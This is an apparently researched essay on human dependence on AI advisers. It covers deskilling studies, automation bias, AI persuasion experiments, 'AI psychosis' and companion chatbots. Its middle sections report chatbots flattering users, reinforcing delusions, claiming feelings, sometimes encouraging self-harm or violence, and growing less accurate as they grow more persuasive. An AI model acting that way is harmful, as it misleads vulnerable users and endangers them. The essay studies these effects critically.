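Suppose a person answering a long series of yes-or-no questions would get 80% right on her own, and her adviser gets 99% right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 21% of the time, and the adviser will be right in 96% of those disagreements. She should therefore defer to it even when she feels fairly sure. But if she always defers, she has no use for her own opinion, and if she stops forming one, she may lose the ability to. After some years she might be unable to manage without the adviser or to tell whether it still deserved her trust, even though following it had made sense every time.

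### The Whispering Earring

The best-known picture of this dilemma is a short story known as "The Whispering Earring", which the blogger Scott Alexander posted in 2012 under the title *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*. The earring first tells every wearer "Better for you if you take me off", and never repeats this. After that, its advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, and it aims only at the wearer's own happiness. It starts with major decisions, moves on to breakfast, and ends by dictating single muscle movements, which the wearer carries out by reflex. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted obeying it, and most became rich and much loved. But the priests who prepared their bodies for burial found that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, had wasted away.

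*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* rejects the moral most readers draw from the story, that people shouldn't hand over their choices even to a benevolent adviser. It argues that an earring that served its wearer's goals so well would have to contain a detailed model of her memories and values, and that this model would still be her in the ways that matter. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objects that the earring makes different and better decisions than she would have made, even though they serve the same goals. The commenter seems right, since a chess player who let a grandmaster choose her moves would still want to win but would no longer be playing.

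A simpler defence of the wearers is that people can exercise their own will by following good advice. A patient who chooses a surgeon after careful inquiry, and then follows the surgeon's advice, is acting on her own judgement about whom to trust. This defence works as long as she could still notice if the surgeon became careless, and go elsewhere. The earring's wearers can't reconsider their trust in this way once they obey by reflex.

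Some of Alexander's first readers thought the wasted brains made the choice too easy. One proposed glasses that would make good decisions more attractive, for example by making junk food taste slightly stale and dishonest business partners look shifty. The wearer would control the strength of the effect and feel that every choice was her own, so it is much harder to say what she would lose.

Another reader asked whether the wearer's judgement would have improved without the earring. The case for always following advice overlooks that each decision is also practice for later ones. An adviser that took this into account would sometimes tell people to work things out for themselves.

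### Losing a skill

A person can lose a skill, never acquire it, or keep it but fail to use it when her adviser is wrong. Researchers have studied these problems separately, and the evidence for each is different.

The most prominent study of lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could turn into cancer. Doctors judge their performance by how often they find at least one adenoma, a common growth of this kind. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked only at examinations without AI. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three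 months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and included more men, which makes them more likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warning against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this to mean that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but an unusually high rate is often partly luck and tends to drop on its own. The doctors also found advanced adenomas,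 the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3%, then 26.7%, then 27.2%. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the less experienced doctors' final rate was no better or worse than their first.

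Both results are consistent with a fall of between 11% and 24% in the odds of finding an adenoma. In Poland the odds fell by 31% after adjustment, but the true fall could plausibly have been as small as 11%. In Norway the experienced doctors' odds could have fallen by as much as 24%. AI had not improved these doctors' results in the first place, so perhaps they paid it little attention and had no chance to become dependent on it.

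If the decline in the Polish study was real, it probably happened too quickly for doctors to have forgotten what they knew. Even doctors with decades of practice may have begun to wait for the marker on the screen instead of searching, and they might drop that habit just as quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study, so the result is no more than an early warning.

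### Never acquiring it

There is better evidence about people who are still learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 52 programmers, run through Anthropic. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

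The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test, an effect of 0.74 standard deviations. This means the average programmer without AI did better than roughly three-quarters of those with it. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers most need when a machine writes the code. The people without AI probably did better on these questions because they had run into more errors and had to fix them.

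How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| What they did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
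| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts finished almost as fast as those who handed over everything, and learned far more. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who were more curious may have asked better questions and remembered more. The trial also measured learning immediately after about half an hour's work.

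*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises other experiments with similar results. In these experiments, AI often raised performance immediately, but what people could later do alone stayed flat or fell, depending heavily on the design. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. Companies can see how people use skills they already have, but their data rarely show whether beginners are acquiring new ones.

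### Missing the adviser's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own knowledge or other evidence should have raised doubts. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested it in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a chatbot. The researchers gave half of the doctors advice with deliberate errors on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

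The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone. Its AI was also wrong half the time, unlike the adviser in the dilemma, though people might be even less watchful with an adviser that almost never fails.

Expertise gives some protection against an AI's errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%. When it was correct, both groups chose correctly about 80% of the time. So a doctor who learns with an AI from the start, and never becomes an expert without it, may be the least able to catch its errors.

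The woman whose adviser is right 99% of the time can use her own opinion to decide which answers to recheck. If she answers each question before hearing the advice and rechecks whenever the two disagree, she rechecks 21% of the answers and has a chance to catch 80% of the adviser's errors. If her own accuracy slips to 60%, she has to recheck 40% of the answers and can catch at most 60% of the errors. Losing skill therefore means that checking takes more work and catches fewer errors, which gives her another reason to stop checking.

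Insisting on human judgement can also make results worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The gap was largest when the AI alone was better than the person alone, presumably because people overruled it when it was right.

### Handing over personal decisions

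When a woman asks an adviser whether to leave her husband, the right answer depends partly on what she cares about. Her judgement on such questions could weaken without her failing any test, whereas quiz answers and colonoscopy findings can be checked for errors.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, they mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. For example, Claude might confirm a user's baseless suspicion, call her partner "toxic",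 or write her messages to him word for word.

One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test with so few levels.

Anthropic reports in its summary of the research that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. The risk was concentrated in private matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these harms, compared with under 1% of those about software.

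Claude seldom pushed people into deferring to its judgement. Users asked what to do or who was right, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. Some sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements, but stayed high when they had come to believe something false, probably because they never found out. In Alexander's story, the absence of regret is part of the proof that the earring is always right, but people with a real adviser may have no regrets only because they can't see the harm.

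The researchers looked at single conversations and could not follow anyone over time. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but people may have become more willing to discuss private troubles.

For the dilemma, though, the study's main limitation is its definition of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference or deskilling as disempowering in themselves, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By this definition, a woman whose adviser was always right and respected her values would hardly count as disempowered, even if she couldn't choose her own breakfast. The low rates are therefore mildly reassuring about bad advice, but we can learn little from them about the effects of good advice. A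 more relevant figure is that about 1 conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance, with users saying things like "I can't get through my day without you".

### Would safe superintelligence demoralise people?

Louis Rosenberg, an early developer of virtual reality, argues in VentureBeat that even a helpful and benevolent superintelligence could be "deeply demoralizing". He thinks people will lose confidence in their own minds once everyone knows a smarter one is available on their phone. His main concern is glasses and earbuds that give advice before the wearer asks. He imagines meeting a colleague whose name he has forgotten. Rosenberg's AI whispers the name and suggests asking about the man's wife, who has had surgery. The colleague is touched and asks about Rosenberg's recent promotion, probably prompted by his own AI.

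Rosenberg offers no data, and some everyday experience counts against his claim. For years, phones have held more facts than their owners know, and chess players have carried programs that could easily beat them, yet few people seem demoralised by either. But phones mostly give answers only when asked. Someone who hears the answer before she starts thinking can't find out whether she would have reached it herself. In Rosenberg's example, neither man can tell whether the other was being kind, which is a loss even if both feel fully confident.

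The closest experiments suggest that working with AI leads to boredom more than despair. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) had more than 3,500 people do tasks such as writing a performance review, some with AI and some without. When those who had used AI moved on to a different task alone, they reported less interest and more boredom than people who had worked alone throughout. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who used AI felt they had learned less than those who worked without it, but both groups said they enjoyed the task.

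These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and the rest of the literature doesn't establish the longer-term effects. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed research published up to the end of 2024. They found few studies of AI's effects on thinking or on how people feel about their lives. Of the studies on thinking, 49% were mainly positive and 44% mainly negative.

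### Hints before answers

AI can also build skill, as it seems to have done for professional Go players. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard students one physics topic in an interactive class and another at home with an AI tutor. The typical student learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. The teachers had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor and told it to lead students through them one step at a time. Rose Wang and colleagues (2024) tested AI suggestions for human tutors in a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 school pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the suggestions were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and their tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. Even in colonoscopy, doctors who had trained with AI went on to do better examinations in a retrospective study of only six doctors, *The implementation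 of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025).

In a study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions, or only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hints version by 127%. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used neither. Students who had used the hints version scored about the same as those with only books, so their gains in practice didn't carry over to the exam. The hints version also had the correct solutions in its instructions, while the ordinary one often made mistakes, so holding back answers may not explain the whole difference between the two chatbots.

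It is unclear whether people would choose such a tool. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, 21 of the 25 AI users whose recordings survived asked for at least one explanation, and requests for explanations outnumbered requests for code. But in an early pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide first or wait for the advice. In an experiment with 199 people, participants followed bad suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Disempowering conversations also get high approval, so a company that follows its users' ratings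 will tend to remove the features that protect their judgement.

Making AI help slightly harder to get may protect people's skills without banning its use. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse in the final round than those who didn't. Weaker solvers may have asked more, so the help may not have caused all of the difference.

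People also have a reason to practise properly when they will have to perform without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Practice habits that the researchers link to AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for major competitions that ban AI. These competitions may select people who already use AI well rather than lead people to use it well, but in both cases the results show who has learned something.

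One of Alexander's readers had a personal version of this rule. He would wear the earring for a day or two each week, and take it off for a month if it ever gave advice he could see no reason for. A doctor would find this harder to do, because the patients she sees on days without AI may get a worse examination. She could instead practise on recorded cases, or commit to her own reading before seeing the machine's answer. That would take some time, but her patients would still get the benefit of the AI.

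## Can AI systems unsettle beliefs and mental health?

A doctor who records her own reading before seeing a machine's can tell when the machine's differs. It is harder for people to keep an independent view while talking with a machine that is trying to change their minds. Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general. In written conversation, AI is now more persuasive than the best human persuaders researchers have tested.

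### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which AI models and people competed to change the minds of 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes without being told which it was, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

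| Persuader | Number of people | Rise in agreement compared with control (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose which policies to argue for, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them spent eight more hours with a coaching tool that let them question the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said. They gained only about a point, which could be due to chance, whereas Go players improved by studying stronger machines.

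In the fourth experiment, an AI and 18 canvassers tried to persuade participants to donate to Save the Children, and participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. In September 2026 the team questioned participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

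### What makes AI persuasive?

The AI's main advantage was how much it could say. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed minds more. But a slower AI also gives people more time to think of objections, so the number of claims may not fully explain the result.

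An earlier set of experiments compared other possible causes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than only telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values made it less persuasive than that basic instruction did.

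Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. The models had only the person's opinion, their reasons for it and, in some tests, details such as age and political party. An AI adviser that had read someone's private messages for ten years might gain much more from tailoring, but nobody has tested this.

Training after the initial stage affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did. The team estimated that using ten times as much computing power in initial training would add 1.6 points, but two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because the company had trained them differently after that stage. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change someone's mind, and used it to choose the most promising of at least 12 replies generated at a time by a small, freely available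 chatbot. This raised the chatbot's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the older, less persuasive version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a strong persuader without using a large company's model or accepting its safeguards.

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. The errors may come from producing so many claims. Participants in the 2026 experiments were very poor at noticing such errors. Whether a persuader got facts wrong had almost no bearing on whether they felt lied to.

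### The limits of persuasion

Being able to convince anyone of anything is much harder than beating a debate champion, and there is no evidence that any AI can do it. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. That is a large advantage, but about half of the opponents still didn't support the policy. The debaters had also chosen policies with reasonable arguments in their favour. Bringing someone round to a housing policy doesn't show that an AI could persuade her to leave her children or give away her savings.

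The participants were also paid volunteers. Outside a study, few people will sit through 14 minutes of facts about a policy they dislike. These results fall far short of the AI-made religion with millions of converts that Amodei imagines. But each persuader in these experiments was a stranger who had one short conversation about the issue. The effects of a companion that someone trusted and talked to every day might build up over time, and these experiments can't rule that out.

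The same ability can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then discuss it with a version of GPT-4. On average their belief fell by about 20%, and it had not recovered two months later. The AI could answer the particular evidence each person gave, which few friends or relatives know enough to do. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) later applied the approach to theories about current events. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), also led by Costello, reports the opposite effect. The same kind of AI can evidently do either, so its effect on people's beliefs depends heavily on what its operator asks it to do.

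### What do clinicians mean by "AI psychosis"?

In some conversations, a chatbot's agreeableness alone seems to encourage a user to believe, for example, that he has invented faster-than-light travel. The operator doesn't have to intend this.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with hallucinations or delusions, which are beliefs that contrary evidence doesn't change. "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis, but clinicians use the term for cases in which such symptoms begin or get worse while someone is using a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, warns that the evidence so far can suggest how chatbots might contribute to psychosis but can't establish that they do.

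The proposed mechanism begins with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them even when they are wrong. Suppose a man who has slept badly for a week suspects that his neighbours are sending him signals. He tells a chatbot, which calls him perceptive and suggests patterns to look for. He takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and returns with a bolder theory. The chatbot's replies draw on the earlier conversation, so it builds on that theory too. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) compares this loop to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. A friend would probably get worried or need to sleep, but a chatbot is available all night. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, add that chatbots also make false claims of their own, which can add to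 a delusion.

There is much more theory than data on AI psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject, six of them conceptual. The seventh tested chatbots on simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and did so more when the users only hinted at them.

Reports on individual patients usually involve other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on his illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital believing she was someone of great importance and hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Over three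 months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not slept for a week, either of which can cause confusion.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about the conversations themselves. The study used an AI model to classify 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to users or their ideas. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or implied that it was conscious.

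The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged them or pointed them to help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. One passage of the paper gives 17% instead, possibly a mix-up with the nearly identical share of cases in which the chatbots discouraged violence. These percentages are based on only 69 messages about self-harm and 82 about violence.

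Moore's team had no comparison group, so their study can't show whether chatbots flatter unharmed users just as much. All 19 people in the study had come forward, or had relatives who did, because something had gone badly wrong.

Danish researchers searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed, according to Moore and colleagues. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* says that AI use eased loneliness in only 32 patients and treats the small number as evidence against a benefit, but by that reasoning 38 would be evidence against harm. Neither figure shows how common these effects are, because psychiatrists had no instruction to ask about chatbots and many patients probably never mentioned them.

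Some psychiatrists and psychologists doubt that "AI psychosis" is new. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out that people with psychosis have long built books, films and new technology into their delusions. A well-known 1919 paper described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them from a distance. This history is a good reason to expect some delusions about AI however chatbots behave. But chatbots, unlike films, can adapt to a person's fears, and Carlbring and Andersson accept that flattery may reinforce psychotic thinking. Researchers still disagree about whether chatbots can cause psychosis in someone with no previous vulnerability.

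### How many people are affected?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with some 800 million weekly users, this meant about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

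These numbers do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. In any group of 800 million people, many will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some of them will tell a chatbot. In American government surveys, more than 1% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. Distress can also lead people to chatbots, and people who describe suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT may get help they would not have sought elsewhere.

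The shares are also uncertain as estimates of how many users have symptoms. When a condition is rare, even a good detector can produce many false alarms. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would equal about 0.05% of users, most of the figure for psychosis and mania. The system would also miss people who hide their symptoms. To find out whether chatbots cause illness, researchers would need to follow similar people who use them to different degrees, and companies hold most of the necessary data. The disempowerment study of Claude counted conversations with the potential to distort beliefs and diagnosed nobody, but the press has presented it as a measure of how often AI psychosis happens, as in Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*.

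A year later, weekly users had passed 900 million, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The article summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting in 2025 to long conversations with ChatGPT. Families and others had filed at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI says its newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. That is a big improvement, but if failures were independent, someone who received 100 such responses would still have a 63% chance of at least one failure. Most failures are probably not dangerous, but a bad answer matters most for users in these conversations.

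### Companionship and loneliness

Randomised trials give better evidence about ordinary users. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but somewhat less dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to help at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

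Across all the groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and socialised less. This is the trial's most quoted result, but the researchers did not control how long people chatted, and lonely people may have chatted more. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) points out that the trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

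In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied how flattery from chatbots affects people's other relationships. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either regularly discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or were not assigned one. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot.

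The difference is small. A randomly chosen person from the group with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than one from the other group about 56% of the time. They did not spend less time with other people, and their mood was no worse. The researchers had also chosen topics on which flattery was likely to do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Even so, the result fits the rest of the study. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand it. Flattery seems to harm relationships partly by making it look harder to get other people to understand us.

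Other studies found benefits. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders a chatbot designed for therapy, and their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations, which the makers of ordinary chatbots don't do for every user, and the study didn't test whether the chatbot works as well as a therapist. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness straight afterwards about as much as talking to a person did. In the survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, most people who used chatbots for their mental health found them helpful and few reported bad experiences, though this is weak evidence that their mental health improved.

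People who feel better after talking to a chatbot may not become less lonely over time. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) asked new university students to message either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks. Messaging a fellow student reduced loneliness, but messaging the chatbot reduced it no more than keeping a short journal did. A chatbot may therefore be most useful to people who have nobody else to talk to, and a poor replacement for human company when it is available.

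### Does greater capability help?

Greater capability can make a chatbot safer. In OpenAI's own tests, clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations judged that GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Digital Trends reports that one outside team also found a substantial improvement in GPT-5.2, and that the non-profit Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. A more capable system can recognise a delusion from subtler hints and notice that a conversation has drifted over several weeks. But it could also elaborate the delusion more convincingly if its training rewarded agreement.

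Ibrahim's chatbots show how much depends on design. The sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions all used the same model, GPT-4o, with different instructions. When 500 people tried all three without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, and they were more likely than people who chose the challenging version to say their choice was easier to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A company that competes for users therefore has a reason to make a capable model more flattering than it needs to be.

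People may compare their friends with an AI companion even if it doesn't flatter them. A companion that remembers every conversation and never gets tired could make people feel understood while telling them the truth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that such systems might affect relationships much as sycophantic ones do. If so, the harm would grow as the systems became more capable, although some people would gain more from being understood than they lost.

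### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The country's internet regulator had published a draft in December 2025 covering services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would ban emotional manipulation and the encouragement of suicide, and require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Providers would have to look for signs of dependence and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companions. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reports that large companies expected to withdraw some products.

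ChatGPT offers some idea of how such measures might work. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that when the service reminded teenagers to take a break, nearly half did so or ended the chat within five minutes, though some would have stopped anyway. Detecting a crisis is harder. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, tested ChatGPT's teen version with more than a dozen accounts and found that it often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active.

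If companies must check whether users are becoming dependent on chatbots, they must also monitor those users' most private conversations. In a country where officials can demand such records, a lonely or suicidal person might tell a chatbot less for fear that someone else would read the conversation.

Rules that covered only products sold as companions would have missed many of the cases that Moore and colleagues studied. Most of the conversations in their study were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI sold as a general assistant. Some people who began by asking such systems about physics or their health ended up in love with them.

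## Can institutions keep up with superhuman output?

China's internet regulator took about seven months to bring its draft rules on human-like AI into force, which is quick for a government. During those months OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the technology had changed before the rules took effect. AI also lets people send work to courts, journals and software teams faster than the recipients can read it.

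### Cultural lag and future shock

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He thought the parts of a culture depend on one another, so when one part changes first, people suffer until the others adjust. One of his main examples was industrial accidents. American factories filled with dangerous machinery after about 1870, but an injured worker still had to sue his employer under legal rules that suited small workshops, and he often lost. Most states began to guarantee compensation only after about 1910, and Ogburn counted the decades in between as the lag.

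His idea assumes that we can tell what a well-adjusted law would look like, but many factory owners in 1890 would have denied that the law was late. It also leaves open whether a government should speed up its laws or hold back the machines.

In *Future Shock* (1970), the journalist Alvin Toffler applied a similar idea to individuals. He used the title phrase for the stress and disorientation of people who go through too much change in too short a time. He relied partly on research by US Navy doctors, who scored sailors on recent events such as a marriage or a death in the family and then recorded who fell ill at sea. In one study of about 2,700 men, the correlation between these scores and illness was only 0.118, so the scores accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in illness. Most of the events were also personal rather than technological. Technology has kept changing since 1970 without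 the mass breakdown Toffler feared, so Ogburn's claim about institutions is better supported.

### A century in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that once AI can replace human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in about ten years. They expect very rapid progress even if AI never improves its own software, computing power stops growing soon, and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now.

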